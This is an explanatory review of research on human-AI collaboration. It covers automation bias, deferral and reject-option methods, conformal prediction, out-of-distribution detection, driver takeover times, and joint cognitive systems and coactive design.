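The assistant also ran in the background when the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often a doctor made the same wrong diagnosis independently. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put a matching diagnosis first 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for doctors who couldn't.

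Many studies of automation bias lack this comparison. Without it, a researcher might have blamed the assistant for all 56 per cent, when most of those errors might have happened anyway. Misleading symptoms can lead the doctor and the assistant to the same error. The remaining 17 percentage points suggest some harm, but the uncertainty is large. The odds of a matching error were 2.1 times as high with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.2, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The paper lists the assistant's maker among its authors' affiliations.

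It may not matter much whether the advice comes from a machine. In another experiment in the same review, physicians saw identical wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups did worse by a similar amount. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be the difficulty of judging any advice on a question one can't answer confidently.

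Doctors can also underuse good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which was no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that conflicted with their first impression, but they didn't measure either. A hospital that countered automation bias by urging everyone to be more sceptical could make this problem worse.

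### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, compares people, AI and the two combined across many kinds of work. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, enough to move an average person to about the 74th percentile of people working alone. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. An organization could therefore often have had better results by giving the whole task to one or the other.

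When the person was better than the AI, combining them usually improved on the person alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. This is plausibly because someone who knows more than the aid can often tell when it is wrong, while someone who knows less has to guess. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options. In tasks where they created something, such as text, the combination seemed to do slightly better than either alone, although few of the experiments tested such tasks and the gain was uncertain.

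Later results mostly fit this pattern. The fictitious Swedish aid was right on 18 of 21 pictures, or 86 per cent, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers than the 75 per cent they achieved with it. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 did better alone than with a doctor. As models improve, there will be more tasks where people are less accurate than the model and introduce more errors than they correct when they override it.

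If a clinic can't legally or safely let the AI decide alone, comparing doctors with and without the AI is more useful than comparing the doctor-AI team with its better partner. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial called MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. With AI support, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do.

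The extra detections didn't come with more missed cancers. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be chance, but the result rules out a large increase. The radiologists in this trial used a real system on ordinary patients, so they saw wrong advice much less often than the participants in Dratsch's study did. Their results are a better guide to everyday screening, while the experiments with planted errors are more useful for predicting what happens when an aid is used on cases it can't handle.

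Some evidence suggests that language models can help doctors in practice too. Cusacovich and colleagues mention a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care when the information arrived in stages. How people use a model may matter as much as its accuracy, which would help explain why GPT-4 made no clear difference in Goh's trial.

### The operator as a signal detector

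Someone checking an aid's advice must detect wrong answers, much as a radar operator must decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise. In 1985, Robert Sorkin and David Woods used signal detection theory to analyse a person working with an automatic alarm. They found that the best alarm setting for the machine alone may not be the best for the machine and person together. A more sensitive alarm catches more faults, but it can also keep a busy operator occupied with false alarms.

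Operators tend to be more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones, though some right answers arouse more suspicion than some wrong ones. Woods's measure of sensitivity is the difference between the average suspicion of wrong answers and that of right answers, in standard deviations. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which the operator rejects the advice. An operator who lowers it rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. To reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, the operator needs greater sensitivity, which could come from better information about the patient or the weather, for example.

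An operator who rejects an answer still has to solve the problem, so the chance of correcting or spoiling it depends on how well they do alone. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the aid is right. The operator rejects a share *f* of its right answers and a share *h* of its wrong ones. Working alone after that, the operator is right with probability *u*. The accuracy of the two together is:

*c*(1 − *f*) + [*cf* + (1 − *c*)*h*]*u*

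The first part is the right advice that the operator accepts. The part in square brackets is the share of cases in which the operator rejects the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

In an invented example, an operator working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and when using the aid rejects 5 per cent of its right answers. In familiar cases, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time and the operator catches 60 per cent of its errors. In unfamiliar cases, the aid is right only 40 per cent of the time, and the operator catches 30 per cent of its errors because they are harder to recognise.

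| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 95% | 40% |
| Operator alone | 80% | 80% |
| Together | 96% | 54% |

In the familiar cases, operators using the aid do slightly better than the aid alone and much better than operators alone. In the unfamiliar ones, they improve on the aid but would have done far better without it. Even if they still caught 60 per cent of the aid's errors, they would be right only 68 per cent of the time. To get back to 80 per cent while accepting nearly all the right answers, they would have to catch 84 per cent of the errors.

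Suppose that 5 per cent of all cases are unfamiliar. The operator and the aid together then average 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 92 per cent for the aid alone and 80 per cent for the operator alone. The unfamiliar cases would account for about two fifths of the remaining errors, but a manager who looked only at the average would not see this and would have good reason to buy the aid.

The real loss could be larger, because the formula assumes that an operator who rejects the advice does as well as if they had never seen it. Smith concludes that early suggestions change how people see a situation, which makes this assumption doubtful. A nurse who rejects a low-risk prediction might still worry less about the patient than if she had never seen it.

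The operator in this example isn't being careless, because accepting 95 per cent of the right answers is close to the best policy for familiar cases if suspicion follows a bell curve. Under the same assumption, the best policy for unfamiliar cases is to reject about 85 per cent of the right answers and 98 per cent of the wrong ones. That brings accuracy to just over 80 per cent, about what the operator would achieve with the aid switched off. But to change policy in time, the operator would have to know that a case was unfamiliar before deciding how far to trust the advice.

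## Can the machine recognise its limits and hand over in time?

Operators could adjust their trust to each case if they knew which cases were unfamiliar to the aid. The aid processes every case first, so engineers have tried to build in a warning for unfamiliar ones. Deferral means that the aid passes a case to a person instead of answering it. This helps only if the aid picks the right cases and the person gets them early enough to act.

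### The price of an answer

The oldest method relies on the model's own confidence. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. Abstaining has a cost, such as the wages of the person who takes over. If an error costs 1 unit and abstaining costs *c*, a model that gives its best answer a probability *p* incurs an average cost of 1 − *p* by answering. Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives in its general form, is therefore to answer only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*.

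If a review costs $6 and an error costs $30, the ratio of the two, *c*, is 0.2, and the model should answer when its answer is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of *c* to show that the model doesn't need an exact probability, since 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50 per cent, so the model should never abstain if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

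This example applies the rule to 1,000 invented cases. The model's confidence is 99 per cent for 600 of them, 90 per cent for 300 and 60 per cent for 100, and these figures match how often it is right. The $6 covers all costs that follow a handover, including those of the person's mistakes.

| Cases the model answers | Wrong answers | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% | $2,280 |
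| The 900 it is at least 90% sure of | 36 | 4% | $1,680 |
| The 600 it is 99% sure of | 6 | 1% | $2,580 |

The option with the lowest error rate here also requires the most human review, at 400 cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a model's performance on the cases it answers and its coverage, the share of cases it answers. A developer can make the error rate look excellent by letting the model answer very few cases, so readers need both figures to judge the model.

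The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed they were known, and cites research by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did badly when the estimates were far off. If the model were right on only 70 per cent of the 300 cases where it put its chance of being correct at 90 per cent, it would still answer them and make 90 errors instead of 30.

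### How often do language models guess?

A language model can abstain by replying that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that leading models guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. This wide range suggests that guessing depends partly on how developers train their models and isn't a fixed limit of the technology.

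A low rate of guessing doesn't by itself make a model's answers more reliable. For example, two hypothetical models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first gets 800 right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, so 100 of its 900 answers (11%) are wrong. The second gets 500 right and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest, so 50 of its 550 answers (9%) are wrong. Their answers are almost equally reliable, although the first model guesses five times as readily. The main difference is that the second model leaves 450 questions to a person, while the first leaves 100.

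Declining a question about an obscure fact is also easier to train and test than recognising a patient unlike any in the training data.

### Unfamiliar cases that look ordinary

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline a case: it may be ambiguous, because it fits more than one answer, or novel, because it is unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label a picture of an airplane as one or the other, because it has learned only the features that separate the two, and the airplane may share some of them.

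Another approach compares the model's internal description of a new input, called its features, with the features of its training data, and flags the input if the two are far apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether such a detector could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network was never trained to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features.

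The National Academies also conclude that a system can detect novel objects only if it has features that distinguish them from known ones. They leave open how much it would help to train the system on huge collections of unrelated images.

Detectors can miss inputs that differ obviously from the training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. In one task, a model that classified skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, had been trained only on images without ink marks. A common distance-based detector scored 31.5 per cent higher on red ink than on black, even though black ink should stand out more. Most of the other methods also did worse when the mark looked unlike the lesion.

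The researchers' explanation is that colour differences fall along directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and many detectors give those directions less weight. The name comes from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Li and colleagues call detecting novelty with such models fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong as practical advice, since some detectors do very well on some tests. *SABRE* (2026) reports scores of around 98 or 99 out of 100 on ordinary photographs. But on images of tissue, several of the same detectors did worse than chance, scoring familiar tissue as more novel than real outliers. Engineers who must choose a detector before seeing the new data can't tell whether it will work well or fail. They can rely on a detector for the kinds of novelty they have tested, but operators are there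 largely to handle situations nobody thought to test.

### One real handover in seven

A detector that works fairly well can still produce mostly false alarms, because cases outside the envelope are rare. If 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are outside it, a detector that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Outside the envelope | Inside the envelope | Total |
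|---|---|---|---|
| Handed to a person | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Kept by the machine | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 cases handed over, about one in seven, are dangerous, and a fifth of the dangerous cases are not flagged. A more sensitive setting might catch 95 per cent of the dangerous cases but wrongly flag 15 per cent of the others. It would hand over 1,580 cases, of which only one in 17 would be dangerous. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.8 per cent for half of the cases handed over to be dangerous at the original catch rate.

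The harm from false alarms depends on the work. A radiologist who receives 495 ordinary scans loses some time but gets the routine practice that Bainbridge's operators lacked. A driver who has taken the wheel unnecessarily six times may be slow to do it the seventh time. The 20 cases outside the envelope that the machine misses are a problem in both settings. They make up only about one in 470 of the cases it keeps, so people have good reason to stop looking for them.

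The workload can also jump without warning. If a hospital replaces a scanner and 30 per cent of its images now fall outside the envelope, the same detector will hand over 2,750 cases instead of 575, almost five times as many for staff to review. Most of these cases are outside the envelope, but the detector misses another 600 dangerous ones.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses language models that share a limited supply of experts. The time it takes to resolve a deferred case then depends on how many others are waiting. Under standard queueing assumptions, if an expert can handle ten cases an hour and eight arrive per hour, each case is finished half an hour after it arrives, on average. If nine and a half arrive per hour, the average rises to two hours.

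If waiting is harmful, the model should answer more of its doubtful cases when the queue for human review is long. That makes sense if the queue is due to chance or a staff shortage. But if it is long because the cases have changed, the model will answer more of them when its answers are least reliable.

### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It guarantees that the set will include the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a common version, which has four steps:

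1. The developer sets aside some cases with known answers, say 99, that the model hasn't trained on.
2. The developer scores how badly the model did on each one, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new case, the set includes every answer with a score no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30 per cent. For a patient with a 50 per cent probability of pneumonia, 35 per cent of heart failure and 15 per cent of chronic lung disease, the set would contain the first two diagnoses. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

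The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the 99 others. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to averages, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes clear, and it can fail for particular groups. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the method on seven kinds of skin condition in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. Its prediction sets included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

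Mehrtens and colleagues warn against letting the machine decide whenever the set contains a single answer and handing over the rest. In their example, a test has two possible results. A model could give both results for 90 per cent of patients and a single wrong one for the other 10 per cent. It would meet a 90 per cent guarantee, yet every definite answer would be wrong. Real models do much better than this, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they will.

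The symmetry no longer holds when new cases come from a different source. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on slides from three medical centres and found that the guarantee failed at two others. It also failed when they kept the original centres and changed only the proportion of slides with tumours. Setting a new cut-off with 1,000 images from the new centres restored the guarantee, but a hospital would first have to notice the change and then pay experts to label the images.

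Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, found a much larger failure. The study trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, using data from a hospital in India. For each patient, the models gave a set of possible answers, which was meant to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. The sets included it for 80 to 98 per cent of other patients from that hospital, but for only 21 to 25 per cent of 97 patients in Boston.

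One of the models gave every Boston patient a single definite diagnosis and was right 23.7 per cent of the time. Exactly that share of the patients had the disease, which suggests that the model diagnosed all of them with it. The test was unusually harsh, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing for the Boston patients and Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values. Most hospitals would see a smaller drop. But a doctor looking at those single diagnoses would have had no sign that the guarantee no longer held.

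### Passing cases to the better judge

Deferral can save people work. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that checks wildlife photographs from the Serengeti for animals. By deferring to people on 1 per cent of the images, the model could cut their work from about 302 hours a month to at most three.

But when a model hands over the cases it is unsure of, people may find those cases hard too. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti images were individually right about 96 per cent of the time. Bondi and colleagues then showed 198 people a selection of deferred images, half of which the model had classified wrongly. With no information about the model, these participants were right 58 per cent of the time. On the images the model got wrong, they did no better than chance.

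Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the decision to pass on a case should also depend on the person's strengths and weaknesses. They called their method learning to defer. The model trains on cases for which the developer has both the right answer and a person's answer, and training minimises the average of:

(1 − *r*) × [model's error] + *r* × [person's error]

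Here *r* is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it, and each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best policy is to pass on a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. This can differ sharply from passing on every case where the model's confidence is below a threshold, as in this invented example with two equally common types of case and a threshold of 80 per cent.

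| | Model alone | Person alone | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 70% | 60% | 60% (person) | 70% (model) |
| Clear scans | 85% | 97% | 85% (model) | 97% (person) |
| Average | 77.5% | 78.5% | 72.5% | 83.5% |

The threshold sends the person the blurred scans, which they read worse than the model does, and the result is worse than either could achieve alone. Learning to defer sends them the clear scans instead, which in principle avoids leftover allocation because people get the cases they are good at, whether or not those cases are hard for the model.

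Deciding when to hand over requires an accurate estimate of how well the person will perform, and people's performance varies. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 per cent of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only 72 per cent late in the morning. Their system takes account of the time and of whether the expert's recent answers were right. In a simulated image-sorting task, it raised overall accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent with an expert whose performance fell sharply, and by one to two percentage points with two steadier experts. They modelled these experts on real people's records but haven't tested the system with working clinicians.

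A system like this sends fewer cases to someone whose results get worse. That is sensible if they are tired, but if they are out of practice, it takes away more of the practice they need. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert has recovered, and they suggest sending the expert an occasional case to find out.

A harder problem arises when neither the model nor the person has met a certain kind of case. Both halves of the formula come from past cases, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. Someone might reasonably prefer the person, who can examine the patient or phone a colleague, but they would have to build in that preference themselves.

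### What people do with a deferred case

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral from answers people gave while working alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method is realistic. They asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. An AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which called for a different treatment. For one group, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong estimates, along with a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

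| | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong estimate shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Overall accuracy stayed seven points below what clinicians achieved without AI, though that gap could be due to chance. Every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect either that some clinicians still took a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or that the displayed estimates drew attention away from the hidden ones.

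Since the researchers knew the right diagnoses, they could hide every wrong estimate. A real detector would miss some, so its results would probably be worse.

In the Serengeti experiment, by contrast, telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58 to 62 per cent. Showing them the model's doubtful prediction lowered their accuracy when that prediction was wrong. In those cases, people who saw only the prediction were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent otherwise. The Serengeti model deferred on whole images, while the medical one gave estimates for some conditions and withheld them for others, which may have made a missing estimate easier to misread.

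These results suggest that a deferral message should leave out the doubtful answer and show clearly that the question is still open. "Pneumonia: not assessed" might work better than a polite note about deferring, though none of these studies tested it.

### How long does a handover take?

A clinician can usually spend several minutes on a deferred case, but a driver may have only seconds. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

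Averages like this can mislead, because many experiments stage an emergency and tell drivers to react. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in ordinary traffic, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 miles per hour, the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over.

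Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In a 2013 study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided faster but generally responded worse. In a 2014 study led by Natasha Merat, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. The three seconds in which most drivers get their hands on the wheel is therefore the wrong basis for deciding how much warning to give.

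The machine therefore has to detect the edge of its envelope well before reaching it. At 70 miles per hour, a car whose camera detects roadworks 150 metres ahead will reach them in less than five seconds. If the roadworks are on its map, it can warn the driver minutes in advance. No such advance warning is possible when a sensor fails suddenly. Designers can gain time by triggering the warning on weaker evidence, but this adds false alarms.

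Handovers can be difficult even on slow-moving ships. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that remote operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Some of these operators follow the incoming information and decide when to take over. Others stay on standby until the ship's system requests help, so they depend entirely on its ability to recognise trouble.

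A timely warning can still leave out information the operator needs. The Comair pilots learned that their autopilot had disconnected, but not that it had been countering a roll. In a fast handover, the operator needs to know what the machine has been doing, what has changed, how long is left and what the machine will do if nobody responds. If there isn't time to take this in, the machine needs a safe response of its own, such as stopping the car.

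### Should the machine decide alone?

If people often fail to improve on the machine's decisions, one option is to stop consulting them. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues involving hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, but on average radiologists did no better with access to it than without. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, even though they and the AI were often judging the same information.

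Moehring suggests that fully automating decisions where the AI is highly confident, and sending people the harder cases, may work better than keeping a person nominally involved in every decision. The MASAI breast-screening trial tested a partial version of this approach. Its software sent most scans to one radiologist instead of two and kept the second reading for the riskiest ones. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist read some of them.

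The argument gets stronger as machines improve. When a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors still makes the results worse overall if they spoil more than about one in 200 of its right answers. Few people could stay below that rate all day, and their time might do more good elsewhere.

The main objection is that the 99 per cent comes from cases inside the envelope. If 1 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, a test on 1,000 contains about ten of them. Even if the machine gets all ten right, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The test also covers only the kinds of unfamiliar case that happened to turn up. The National Academies say that meaningful safety metrics for a machine-learning model are nearly impossible to develop while the system can't recognise that it has left its operational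 design domain. A model can be highly confident even when it mistakes an airplane for a cat, so high confidence doesn't show that the system is still inside that domain.

Unfamiliar cases are a good reason to doubt the machine, but they don't show that a reviewer would help. The clinicians who saw wrong estimates did worse than those who saw none. To justify keeping a reviewer, an organization needs evidence that the person catches errors in unfamiliar cases.

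Removing the person is easier to defend when people discover mistakes quickly and can undo them. A misread address on a letter usually meets both conditions, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the next screening round. Checking a random sample of cases can shorten the delay. If people judge 200 of every 10,000 automated cases without seeing the machine's answers, a rise in its error rate from 1 to 5 per cent would increase the expected number of errors in the sample from two to ten.

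## What is a joint cognitive system?

A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that designers treat as one unit and judge by what it achieves as a whole. Deferral, by contrast, sends each case to either the machine or a person to handle largely alone. In a joint system, a dispatcher and a route program would both plan around the same storm. The program might compare hundreds of routes while the dispatcher asked a pilot which way the storm was moving.

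Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced the idea of a joint cognitive system in 1983. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their paper, describes a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. People and some machines fit this description. The paper also points out that designers build assumptions about the operator into every machine. For example, a program that displays only one route suits an operator who only needs an answer.

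Their 2005 book defines a cognitive system as one that changes its behaviour based on experience in order to hold off disorder, according to Bade's review, *Cognitive systems* (2008). That definition includes whole organizations. Baxter explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that a person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using a tool is a joint system, and so are two people working together. The analyst draws the boundary to suit the question. A study of one flight's fuel use might include the dispatcher, the program and the crew, while a study of crowded airspace would also need the controllers.

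A person using a hammer also counts as a joint cognitive system, but in practice, Baxter says, researchers concentrate on systems with at least one of three features: getting a result takes some planning, the tool is partly unpredictable, or the situation changes at a pace the user doesn't control. Rerouting an aircraft involves all three.

### A different question for designers

Woods proposed in 1985 that a person and machine together should do better than either could alone. Many real combinations fall short of this demanding standard. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Such a pair is still a joint cognitive system, but a badly designed one.

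Function allocation starts with the question of who does what. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to ask how each party can follow, question and redirect the other. Bade mentions a law from their 2006 book, named after Woods, under which two parties aren't cooperating if either does the whole job. The circuit designer with the five loose wires could only do everything himself or leave it all to the program.

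Someone still has to decide who does what, but the division of work can change during the job. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes a study by Emilie Roth and colleagues of military transport scheduling. The machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When people could adjust the settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have found alone. The ten-level scale of automation doesn't cover this arrangement because it assumes that the machine produces the options and the person picks from them.

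### Advice as evidence

Woods argued that people should treat a machine's output as evidence to use in making their own decision, not as a solution to accept or reject. The value of that evidence depends heavily on the machine's design.

If the makers of a route program set it to warn more readily, it will miss fewer storms, but each warning will be weaker evidence of trouble, as with the detectors of unfamiliar cases. The program displays the same message, "reroute advised", at either setting, so a dispatcher needs to know how often the warnings are right.

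Woods also drew on studies by James Alty and Michael Coombs of people who went to a university's computer specialists for help. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for certain facts and then announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the person had. In the better sessions, the two worked out together which facts mattered and what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good adviser should answer questions about a plan, such as what could go wrong and what would follow from a change. For example, a dispatcher might ask what happens to the eastern route if the storm grows.

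These studies examined people advising people, so their findings may not fully apply to machines. The expert systems of 1985 could rarely hold such a conversation. Language models can, but a fluent answer about the storm may still be wrong.

### Different contributions

An operator who solves the whole problem separately and then compares answers with the machine is working redundantly. Woods thought designers relied too much on this redundancy and should look for ways to combine the different knowledge that the operator and machine have. Engineers face a similar choice between identical and different backup equipment, since a second pump of the same model may fail for the same reason as the first.

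For example, a program misses 10 of every 100 dangerous storms. One reviewer works from the same forecast as the program and misses nine, eight of which the program also missed. Another reviewer relies on pilots' reports and misses 20, only two of which the program also missed. If only one of them needs to detect a storm, the program and the first reviewer together miss eight, while the program and the second miss two, so the second reviewer is the better partner despite missing more storms alone.

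This benefit disappears if the second reviewer sees the program's answer first and stops looking. Woods thought redundancy might suit work where the main problem is that people forget things or are inconsistent. He advised designers to find out what goes wrong in the existing work before building anything. If people settle on an explanation too early, for instance, an aid that offers its own solution could make that worse.

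### Seeing, predicting and redirecting

People and machines can combine what they know only if each can follow and influence the other. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) says that people need to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they recognise a need to intervene.

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people work together. Members of a team agree to cooperate, often without saying so. They can predict and direct one another, and they maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. The agreement includes a duty to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on the emergency lights to warn other drivers not to rely on the usual rules. The Comair autopilot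 gave no comparable warning that it was about to stop countering a roll.

Common ground also takes work. During an Army exercise, a brigade commander phoned an officer to check that he had noticed a change on their shared map. The display had shown the change to everyone, but the commander couldn't tell from it who had seen the change.

A machine that reports trouble has to do so at the right time. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and his co-authors say such alarms tend to go off too early or too late because they don't account for the situation. They also say that a machine that adapts to its operator may suit the operator better but may be harder for the operator to predict.

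Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a design method with three requirements. Observability means that each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and understanding of the task. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, for example with an order, a suggestion or a warning. They advise designers to provide only as much of each as the job needs, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

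### Rerouting an aircraft around storms

Coactive design begins by splitting a job into subtasks. The designer rates how well each party could do each subtask, using green for fully able, yellow for not entirely reliable, orange for needing help and red for unable. The designer then uses the same colours to rate how much each party could help another. Green means that the help saves effort, yellow that it makes success more likely, orange that it is essential and red that no help is possible. The colours show where the parties need to work together, and the designer works out what each must see and be able to change.

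The table below applies the method to a dispatcher and a route program, with words in place of colours.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What the dispatcher must see and be able to change | What the program must receive and be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot storms | Program, if they are in the forecast | Dispatcher, with pilots' reports | See the forecast's age; move a storm on the map | Receive the reports; alert the dispatcher |
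| Judge the forecast | Dispatcher, not always reliably | Program, with records of past errors | See where the storm could go; change the odds the program uses | Receive the dispatcher's odds; question them if past errors suggest otherwise |
| Find routes | Program, quickly | Dispatcher, by setting limits or sketching | See the limits behind each route; change them | Receive limits and sketches; add routes to the options |
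| Calculate fuel and time | Program | Dispatcher, by spotting a bad input | See the winds and weight used; correct them | Receive corrections; update every route |
| Choose a route | Dispatcher and captain | Program, by testing routes against a moving storm | See the cost of each route if the storm moves; edit any part | Receive the choice; warn if fuel is short |
| Watch the storm in flight | Program and crew | Dispatcher, with new reports | See the last point for turning; set when the program warns | Receive new weather; reopen the choice |

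A program that only recommends a route can do much of this. It detects storms in the forecast, finds a route and calculates the fuel. But it fails when someone needs to judge the forecast. The dispatcher is better placed to do that, but can't see or change the program's assumption that the forecast is certain. Rejecting the route doesn't help much, because the program gets no information about what was wrong and will base its next suggestion on the same forecast.

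In the earlier example, a southern detour added 20 minutes, and a storm drifting across the direct route would delay the flight by 90. The detour is better on average if the chance of drift is above 20 ÷ 90, or about 22 per cent. A dispatcher could enter an estimate of 30 per cent, and the program would recommend the detour. If a pilot then reported that the storm was moving away, the dispatcher could lower the estimate to 10 per cent, and the program would return to the direct route. With a program that only recommends, the dispatcher would have to work this out unaided.

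Giving people these controls doesn't guarantee they will use them well. Pilots with the request version of the flight planner could set their own limits on turbulence and rain, but three of the ten still chose the poor route over Texas.

### A robot that couldn't check its grip

Johnson and his co-authors used coactive design in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap. To encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous, DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and limited the data teams could send.

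The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because, as their table showed, the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. They then let the operator step through the script and preview each movement, but any error still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

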